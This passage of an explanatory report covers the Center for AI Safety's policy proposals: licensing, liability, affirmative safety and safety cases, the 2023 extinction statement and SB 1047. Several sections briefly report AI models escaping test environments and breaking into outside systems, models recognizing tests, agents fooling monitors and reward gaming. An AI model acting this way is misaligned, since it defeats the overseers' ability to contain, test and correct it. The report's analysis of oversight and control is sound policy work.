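The main measure is to restrict access to dangerous models by offering them only through cloud services that check who their customers are. Export controls, or limits built into the chips, would keep computing power from people who wanted to run such a model themselves. Customer checks fail once somebody publishes the weights, so Hendrycks and colleagues say a developer should have to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it openly. They also warn companies not to treat this as permission to hide harmless information, such as where their training data came from. In late 2026 the Action Fund was still asking Congress for a know-your-customer law.

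The 2023 recommendations on biology include closer scrutiny of models built for biological research. Developers of general-purpose models would take biological data out of the training set or remove biological abilities from the finished model. Other recommendations are to test wastewater to spot outbreaks early, disinfect with ultraviolet light, and make better protective equipment. These measures would help against a pathogen from any source, including one that a terrorist designed with a downloaded model. But they are mostly work for health agencies, and an AI regulator could not order them.

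Software that flags unusual behaviour would catch some of the misuse that gets past the access rules, if attackers cannot learn to evade it. The chapter's remaining measure is legal liability, which is meant to make companies take precautions without waiting for a regulator to order them.

### AI race: common rules, or a single project

A company that delays a model to test it falls behind only if its rivals do not delay too. Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument for safety regulation is that a legal standard binding all companies removes this disadvantage. They want the rules in place before a disaster, and they want them to favour companies with higher standards over companies with better lawyers. The regulator would need its own experts so that it did not depend on the companies it oversaw.

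CAIS soon made this more specific. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US federal agency, received more than 1,400 responses when it asked the public how to govern AI. *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, which CAIS published in June 2023, reports that CAIS's response supported licences for frontier models. Before training one, a company might have to protect it against theft and plan for accidents. Startups and open-source developers would probably not need a licence.

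Governments mostly settled for voluntary commitments from AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to safety commitments. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #36* called voluntary commitments insufficient. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers have since published frameworks for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models. Voluntary commitments are a weak remedy for a race because a company can drop them when a rival pulls ahead. California's SB 1047 would have made some of these commitments legally binding.

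The chapter's most specific proposal is that nuclear-armed states should keep making clear, at home and abroad, that a human being will always decide whether to launch. This would interrupt the path to automatic retaliation at the last step. States can make this commitment without giving up any weapons, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep it. It also does not change the warning systems, and an officer with five minutes to judge an AI system's alarm may do little more than approve it. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in November 2024.

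To address the race between states in general, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest informal agreements, standards or treaties, preferably with strong verification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such efforts, found that many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* adds that direct public control of general-purpose AI may eventually be necessary. Nations could build advanced AI together in one project, as they study particle physics together at CERN, the laboratory near Geneva. This would end the race only if the members also stopped their own companies and armies from competing with the project. CERN never had that problem because particle collisions weren't lucrative. A joint project would also put the most powerful AI in very few hands, so it could worsen the misuse by those in power that the paper describes elsewhere.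 Governments have not built one, and private companies still make the leading models.

### Organizational risks: what a company can do by itself

Most of the ten suggestions here need no new law. Companies should hire outside "red teams" to attack their models and find dangerous behaviour, release models in stages, review research before publishing it and prepare plans for accidents. Their information security may eventually have to match that of the best government agencies, since other states will try to steal the model weights.

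A chief risk officer would review decisions to train or release a model, so that they did not depend on the chief executive's whim, and an audit team would report directly to the board. In the paper's story about weak safety culture, a company hires such an officer only to comply with regulation. The other executives overrule the officer twice, and the officer resigns without speaking publicly because all employees have signed a non-disparagement agreement. The position therefore does little for safety unless its holder can stop a launch or speak publicly about one.

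Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that at least 30% of a company's research scientists work on safety. They count one paper on AI safety for every fifty on general capabilities, which agrees with the 2% figure in the Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*. A company could reach 30% largely by changing job titles. Training a model to please its users, for example, makes it less offensive but also more capable, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn against companies that present such work as safety research. They recommend testing whether a method improves safety relative to general ability. A quota based on that test would be harder to fake but much harder for an inspector to apply.

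Outside testing has advanced further than the rest of this list. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI did this voluntarily and picked the assessors itself, whereas a regulator's red team would not depend on the company's continued willingness to be tested.

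### Rogue AIs: limits, switches and research

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies not deploy an AI system in the riskiest settings until research shows that it is safe. One example is giving a system an open-ended goal such as "make as much money as possible", which gives it more reason to acquire resources than a narrow task does. Another is using a system to run critical infrastructure, where people might not dare to switch it off.

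They also propose a "symmetric international off-switch" that would let the United States, Britain, China and other countries quickly deactivate AI systems worldwide. They do not explain "symmetric", but it presumably means that everyone's systems stop together, so that no country falls behind by using the switch. Each state would want proof that a rival could neither use it alone nor keep hidden machines running. Governments would have to know where AI runs and who runs it, so Hendrycks and colleagues see customer checks as groundwork for the switch. The switch also depends on the limit on AI in infrastructure, because if power grids relied on AI, shutting it down could cause a disaster.

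By 2026 OpenAI had a system for tracking and stopping its own AI workloads, called Control Room, which it announced on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. No comparable system works across companies or countries, though the idea of joint off-switches between rival states came up again in the later debate on deterrence.

Liability for cloud providers would be a looser substitute. Providers that had to pay for damage done by AI agents on their servers would look for dangerous ones and shut them down, together acting as a decentralized off-switch. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this fails if the agents can fool the monitors. The idea became less hypothetical when models escaped their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, the University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) pointed out that such agents might survive on various internet hosts and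 that the law would have to decide who is liable for the harm.

The last recommendation is technical research in four areas: making the AI systems that grade other AI systems harder to fool, getting models to report their internal state honestly, understanding how models work internally, and finding and removing their hidden abilities. These address proxy gaming and deception, but none deals directly with goal drift.

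### Common ground with researchers on present harms

Around the same time, CAIS published *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page document that endorsed three measures others had designed for other purposes. Two came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI. The third came from the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft.

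The AI Now brief, dated 14 April in Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. Its authors included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on hypothetical future AI. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, companies could not fix these models' harms only at the point of use, because the original developer had already chosen the data and the design. CAIS's director signed an open letter making the same case.

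CAIS said it looked to this group because the regulations the two camps wanted had "considerable overlap" and would be easier to pass if the camps agreed. Each measure therefore had to serve both camps.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent both defamatory answers and disasters, because it must pay for what its model does. Human oversight, the measure from the EU draft, lets a person override a biased decision today and might let someone disable a hazardous system later. Oversight becomes weaker as systems get faster or learn to deceive the person watching them.

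The third measure was scrutiny of development, especially of training data. AI Now wanted companies to be accountable for the data they use, and CAIS added that scrutiny could reduce algorithmic bias and unpaid use of copyrighted work. CAIS also hoped it would help prevent AI systems from learning the wrong goals and would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". The link between scrutinizing data and preventing wrong goals is weak. OpenAI's boat-racing agent went wrong because of how the game awarded points, which an audit of a dataset would not have found. Slowing research was CAIS's own aim and did not follow from the brief's arguments about present harm.

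*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper about extreme risks, also supports cooperation, on the grounds that present and emerging harms often share mechanisms and solutions. The EU's final AI Act, adopted in 2024, included duties for general-purpose models, as the AI Now brief had recommended. By contrast, most companies' voluntary frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only a minority cover matters such as discrimination at scale.

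### Liability: when the harm is larger than the company

American tort law already requires everyone, including AI companies, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the company broke this duty, which is difficult when even the company does not understand its model. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the company's activity caused the harm.

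Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards strict liability without insisting on it. They say strict liability would push companies to reduce risk and buy insurance, so that prices would reflect harm to outsiders. But they add that any liability regime should cover harms a company could have averted through more careful work, which sounds closer to negligence.

A driver who pays for petrol but not for the pollution will drive too much. Similarly, a company that keeps the profits from a risky model while others bear the danger will take too many risks. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that AI developers are in this position because they do not bear the costs of harm that is spread across society. Gabriel Weil, also a legal scholar, explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that if the law makes the company pay for the harm, it should take the right amount of care.

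Liability deters a company too little when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, the expected cost is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. If the company that built it is worth $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that, because bankruptcy ends the payments. Its expected loss is therefore only $1 million a year, a tenth of the cost it imposes.

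Now suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the risk. It saves the public $5 million a year, but under strict liability it saves the company only $500,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Under a negligence rule, buying the safeguard might free the company from liability altogether, but that would still save it only $1 million a year.

The largest AI developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay for $10 billion of harm, but not for a much larger catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* uses the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly what American agencies use when they weigh regulations, the damages would come to $10 trillion. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that CAIS cares about most, including human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

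One remedy is compulsory insurance, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some kinds of harm. If the company in the example had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million a year, or $5 million with the safeguard. Spending $3 million on the safeguard would then save it $5 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can estimate the 0.1% risk and recognize a good safeguard. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, doubts that insurers can do either, because their attempts to do so in cybersecurity did little to reduce their customers' exposure. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion loss, however well it judged the risk.

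Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, could work without an insurer. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes using them for harms too large for any company to pay for. When a smaller harm occurred, courts would have to set the damages to reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

In the example, suppose the same carelessness also creates a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million accident. The company escapes $9 million a year of the expected cost of the large disaster. A court can recover this by adding $900 million to the award for the small accident, since 1% of $900 million is $9 million. With compensation, the company would owe $950 million, which it could just afford. If the small accident were half as likely, the extra award would have to be $1.8 billion, which the company could not pay. The method works only if warning accidents are fairly common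 and come from the same fault as the disaster.

Existing law is also an obstacle. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no precedent allows a court to base them on harm that might have happened but did not.

Other reformers would rely less on liability. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares it with two alternatives: immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose their practices, and a no-fault fund that compensates victims quickly. Immunity may encourage openness but removes the financial pressure that CAIS wanted. A fund has the same drawback unless companies pay into it according to the risk they create.

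Strict liability for AI catastrophes was still a proposal in July 2026, when Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, asked lawmakers to treat the most powerful models like other ultrahazardous activities. Courts may impose it before lawmakers do. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of 24 November reported lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

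### Affirmative safety: who has to prove what

Liability applies after harm occurs, but affirmative safety is meant to work beforehand by requiring a company to give positive evidence that its plans are safe before carrying them out. CAIS's newsletter compared this to how drug companies must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that their products are safe.

When the evidence is inconclusive, a company can go ahead if a regulator must prove danger, but has to wait if it must prove safety itself. Hendrycks and colleagues defend making the company prove safety, arguing that nobody needs evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse Russian roulette.

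They would apply the rule before training as well as before release, since a model can be dangerous while still in the laboratory. The company would have to predict the new system's capabilities, explain its plans for monitoring, deployment and security, and show that it has a sound procedure for later decisions. *Taking control*, a set of proposals from October 2023, went further and would have prohibited development above a certain amount of compute unless the developer provided such evidence.

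Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, that testers find the flaw 70% of the time, and that one flawed model in a hundred would cause a catastrophe. After a clean test, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 3.2% (0.03 ÷ 0.93), and the chance of a catastrophe is about 32 in 100,000.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives, as examples of acceptable risk, 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for economic shock and concentration of power. The regulator would set the limits and the developer would prove that it stays within them. The paper attaches no period to the numbers, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to meet them per year or per model.

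The model for such limits is nuclear power, where a reactor's design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have nothing equivalent. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for several kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour:** what the model does under a wide range of inputs, including attacks by red teams. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice helps to train the model, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or learned to satisfy the novice.
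- **Internal workings:** whether the developer can tell an honest model from a deceptive one when both give identical answers, using only tools that examine what happens inside.
- **Development:** mathematical proofs that a training method, a chip or a piece of code has certain safety properties.
- **Operations:** the company's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

At the time, only the first and last kinds of evidence were of much practical use. Research on models' internals could not yet meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety, and there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems. Behavioural evidence was also flawed, since some models already recognized when they were being tested. A strict regulator applying these terms could reasonably have refused every frontier model. Supporters can say that a burden of proof is meant to have this effect,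 while opponents can say that it amounts to a ban.

### Safety cases in 2025 and 2026

Companies have adopted the idea under the name "safety case", which means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage them and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has published sketches of them.

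Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found that work on AI safety cases has kept the name but lost much of the method. In aviation and nuclear power, the safety argument begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions mostly try to show, once a model is finished, that it has no dangerous abilities or that safeguards contain them. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers do not adopt these methods, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs. They also warn of "paper safety", documents that only confirm what a company has already decided.

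Unlike the current practice they criticize, CAIS's recommendation started before training. But AI developers may have a reason for starting late. Nobody can predict how a change in training data will alter a model's behaviour as confidently as an aircraft engineer can predict how a thicker spar will change the load a wing can bear.

OpenAI moved closer to the 2023 proposal in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Two months later it introduced reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and then to release.

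A recent incident shows how easily one false premise can undermine such an argument. A case for continuing a risky test would naturally rest on the claim that the model cannot leave its test environment. But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The largest remaining difference is that CAIS's licensing proposal would require a company to convince an authority that could refuse it a license, whereas OpenAI reviews its own case. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that governments would need to build the expertise to evaluate companies' claims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest tying safety documentation to liability, as other industries do. A court could then compare a company's promises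 with its actions, which would give the company some reason to write an honest safety case even without a regulator to read it.

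## Winning recognition of the risk: the 2023 extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a list of measures before many people were interested in them. According to its June 2023 newsletter, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed early that year at the idea that AI could cause human extinction. On 30 May CAIS published a statement meant to make the subject respectable. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

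### How the statement came about

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed a single sentence instead of the usual long letter because more people could agree with it. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

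The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aims, according to its preamble, to help people voice concerns about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" that many experts share those concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. Researchers who worry in private and assume that their colleagues would scoff have a reason to keep quiet. If all of them reason this way, the field looks unconcerned even though many of its members are worried. In the New York Times report on the statement, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concerns only in private.

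CAIS gathered the signatures in an order that suited this aim. It first showed the sentence to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. Employees at the major AI companies signed next. Later signers took less risk because they could see who had signed first.

CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Verification had been a problem for an earlier letter, published in March 2023. That letter leaked before its release date, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that this made signatures hard to verify. Some people on the list said they had never signed.

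### Who signed and who did not

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and a researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

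Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research, thought fears of extinction far-fetched. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. At least two Meta employees did sign, and CAIS listed one of them, a director of marketing science, under "AI Scientists". By July 2026, Meta staff were among more than 1,200 AI workers who had asked Washington for help with a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

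Two signatories had financial ties to CAIS. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation had provided most of its early funding, and Jaan Tallinn later became the Action Fund's best-documented donor. These ties don't make their opinions insincere, but their signatures shouldn't be counted as independent judgements.

### Authority, comparison and silence

The sentence contains no argument, so its force depends on who signed it. That was an efficient way to reach busy politicians, who can't assess a theory of goal drift but can recognize the people who wrote the standard textbook. But a list of signatories doesn't show how many people were asked and declined, or what the rest of the field thinks.

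The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already accept responsibility for addressing and on which rival states have sometimes cooperated. Whether AI belongs among them depends on how serious those dangers are, which AI researchers are no better placed to judge than anyone else. Some less famous signatories are therefore important, such as Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford. The statement does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. Some supporters guessed that including it would have invited party-political attacks.

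Read literally, the sentence ranks priorities and does not estimate the danger. A person who thought extinction very unlikely could still sign because they believed even a small chance deserved serious effort. CAIS's own press release blurred this distinction with a headline that put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War".

The statement deliberately proposed no policy measures. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks told the New York Times, because that "dilutes the message". He had nearly that many to offer, since the paper CAIS published a month later made 24 suggestions. But each one would have lost the statement signatures. A company head who accepts licensing may reject strict liability, and an academic who wants more safety research may distrust both.

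*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a report by the German broadcaster DW, noted that the statement did not specify the risks, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. According to *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023), Hendrycks filled in some of these details by email, mentioning engineered pathogens, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer simply shut it down.

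### Two letters that asked for something

The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit concerned with AI, organized both the March 2023 letter and an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human minds), each of which contained a demand.

| | March 2023 letter | CAIS statement, May 2023 | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A six-month pause in developing the largest models | None | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
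| Signatories at first | More than 1,000 | More than 350 | Hundreds of public figures |
| Well-known names | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, will.i.am |
| Who stayed away | Most staff of the leading AI companies | Meta's leaders | The heads of the leading AI companies |

The wording of the 2025 demand comes from *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, and the names come from Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Neither letter achieved its goal. No leading developer stopped work for six months in 2023, and no government had banned superintelligence by late 2026.

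The people who could have granted these demands signed only CAIS's statement, which required nothing of them. CAIS's approach was better for establishing that the concern was respectable, which was all Hendrycks said he wanted from it. But it put no pressure on companies, since Altman could sign the statement and carry on as before.

Krueger has since moved towards making demands himself. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026), an essay written in January 2026, puts extinction above other risks instead of alongside them. He told the Canadian committee that the world should slow or pause AI development, and that one simple way to stop the race would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

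### What governments did next

Some officials responded to the statement directly. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she answered seriously this time, but said only that AI was powerful and that its risks had to be mitigated first. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Sunak also quoted it in an October speech announcing Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, but said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at that point.

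Krueger later helped build that institute, spending six months there before leaving in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. His role directly links the statement to a public body, although the British government might well have recruited him anyway.

CAIS claimed more than this. Its June newsletter presented two other events as signs that policymakers were paying attention: a new White House research plan that called for work on existential risk from AI, and a meeting at which Sunak pressed AI companies to put guardrails in place. But the White House had published the plan on 23 May, and Sunak had met the company heads on 24 May, so neither can have been an effect of a statement published on 30 May. Britain had also committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI in April. Governments were probably already acting, and could then quote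 the statement to justify what they were doing. Nobody has shown that any government would have decided differently without it.

### "It was marketing"

Sceptics thought that warning that a product might end the world was also a way to boast about its power. They suspected the AI companies wanted rules that they could afford to follow and newcomers could not. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had told the Senate that AI needed regulation, and he supported a licence for makers of the largest models. Timnit Gebru, who had worked with the AI Now Institute on regulating general-purpose models, objected to hearing about dangerous AI agents from people who had invested billions in building them.

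The usual reply is that most of the signatories were academics, who would gain nothing from licences. This is a good answer to the charge that the statement was a company project, but a weaker one to the charge that companies benefited from it, since they could have benefited without organizing it.

Nobody can inspect the companies' motives for signing, so their later actions are better evidence. A firm that wanted regulation as a barrier against smaller rivals should have welcomed a binding safety law. OpenAI and Google, whose leaders had signed, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Their opposition counts against the theory that they were seeking rules, but it fits a simpler suspicion, that signing demanded little of them and they never expected it to lead to constraints.

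### How much the experts' worry is worth

Some critics thought there was too little evidence of an extinction risk to justify any such statement. The four sources give reasons to take the possibility seriously, but the paper that sets them out describes its account of rogue AI, the source most closely tied to extinction, as speculative. The signatories were therefore relying on judgement where data were missing, and it is fair to ask how widely others shared that judgement.

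Surveys are a better measure of how widely researchers share this concern than a list of signatories, because they also reach people who disagree. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

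The same project's 2022 survey had also found medians of 5% and 10%. So the statement did not visibly change what researchers believed, which fits Hendrycks's claim that people were already concerned but had kept it private. The two surveys sampled different sets of conferences, though, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

Other forecasters were much less worried. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and people with a strong record of predicting world events debated one another's estimates for months. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the proven forecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap.

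Even the lower figure would support the sentence as written. If AI has a 0.38% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is about 30 million deaths, roughly twice the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. This reasoning assumes that spending money would lower the risk, which neither survey tested. It also relies on a forecast of an unprecedented event, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to such an event.

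People can also be experts in building AI without being experts in how it might go wrong. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025 and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who learn them.

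### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Human Rights Watch and others argued that scientists should deal with the known harms of AI, such as biased decisions and surveillance, and that talk of extinction would draw attention away from them. CAIS answered that societies can manage several risks at once and that one set of rules, such as the liability rules the AI Now Institute also wanted, can address many of them.

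Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits, then measured how worried they were about the different risks. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

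Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but did not make them less concerned about the immediate harms. Because participants were randomly assigned headlines, the headlines must have caused the difference. The result undermines the version of the objection that assumes each person has a fixed amount of worry.

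Critics of the statement were mostly concerned about the limited resources of institutions. A legislature has limited time, a newspaper has limited front-page space, and a foundation that funds research on rogue AI has less to give to work on discrimination. An experiment on individual readers can't measure these limits. It also recorded reactions just after people had read a few headlines, not after months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi have shown that the public can hold both concerns, but the criticism about agendas and budgets remains untested.

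### What the polls can show

CAIS's press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That poll predates the statement, so it is a rough baseline. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's comparison of five surveys. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

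The 61% and 73% figures come from different questions, so the 12-point gap between them doesn't show that the statement raised concern. People can more easily say they are "somewhat concerned" that something *could* threaten survival than agree that it does threaten humanity's future, so the real rise may be smaller, or there may have been none.

Even asking identical questions would not isolate the statement's effect, because too much else happened in between. More than a billion people now use AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a real company, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that by September existential risk was part of mainstream political debate. No comparable group of Americans lived through those three years without the statement. The best chance of isolating its effect was to ask the same people the same question just before and just after 30 May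 2023, but Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's testimony that month would still have made the result hard to interpret. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are more informative, although they tested headlines rather than the statement.

Polls by campaigners call for even more caution. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters wanted human oversight of AI. The poll asked people to choose between opposing statements, and hardly anyone will choose AI that nobody oversees. Respondents give up nothing by expressing support this way, much like people who sign a statement that makes no demands.

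### From experts to YouTubers

CAIS has since renamed the statement's page the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* and added a link inviting readers to take action. On 8 October 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that it had launched three initiatives within a week to mobilize people with their own audiences, including online creators and the music industry.

Five days later, its newsletter covered the launch of Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #83* as a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. CAIS is to deliver the movement's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", under which governments would track advanced chips and a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check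 compliance. In its list of dangers, the words "human extinction" link to the 2023 statement.

Earlier results had made creators look like a good investment. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views for all its own YouTube videos in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* mentions a campaign, run with groups such as CAIS, that reached more than 2.5 million views through five creators. Team Human advertises creators with over 300 million subscribers, a total across channels that counts many people more than once. Mark Rober, who makes science videos, accounts for 83 million.

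The campaign reverses most of the choices made for the 2023 statement. It makes a demand, and it asks the public to sign instead of the experts whose knowledge impressed politicians in 2023. The new signatures matter to politicians because the signatories vote, and the campaign collects each person's postal code so that it can send the name to their own representative.

People still sign for different reasons. One creator on the site wants to protect the environment, another wants to fight misinformation, and a third cites the July break-in. A broad coalition is harder to hold together once it has a demand, because a government could satisfy some of these people with measures that do nothing to slow AI.

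The demand is also in tension with the Action Fund's promise to maintain American leadership in AI. The two are compatible if every country slows down together and the United States keeps its lead, but a rival would have little reason to sign such an agreement. President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown in September, and on the 29th, just before Team Human's launch, he published an accord in which six American companies, including Meta, made voluntary safety commitments.

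## Turning the risk into a bill: California's SB 1047

The one-sentence statement of 2023 attracted signatures partly because it proposed no policies. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, had to specify which AI models were dangerous enough to regulate, what their makers should do, and what they should pay if they didn't do it.

### Who wrote the bill

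In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member whose name is on it, but California calls that member the author. In California, a sponsor is a person or group that brings an idea or a draft to a legislator and campaigns for it, while the legislature's own lawyers write the formal text (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). Groups don't have to declare the role. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, counted 712 bills with declared sponsors in the 2013–14 session, and everyone it interviewed thought the total number of sponsored bills was higher.

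A California State Assembly analysis from June 2024 listed three sponsors of SB 1047: the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice was a youth movement founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action was a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI to be shared more widely.

Wiener became interested in the risks through conversations in San Francisco and published an outline of a bill before he had partners to write it. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the three groups then helped put "technical meat on the bones". Calvin also said that CAIS had set up the Action Fund partly because Wiener had been in touch.

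The opinion site Pirate Wires, which campaigned against the bill, went further in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claiming that CAIS and Hendrycks "drafted the bill in all but name". Calvin described Wiener as deeply involved in the details. Both can be true, since a senator may closely supervise a bill whose technical parts someone else wrote.

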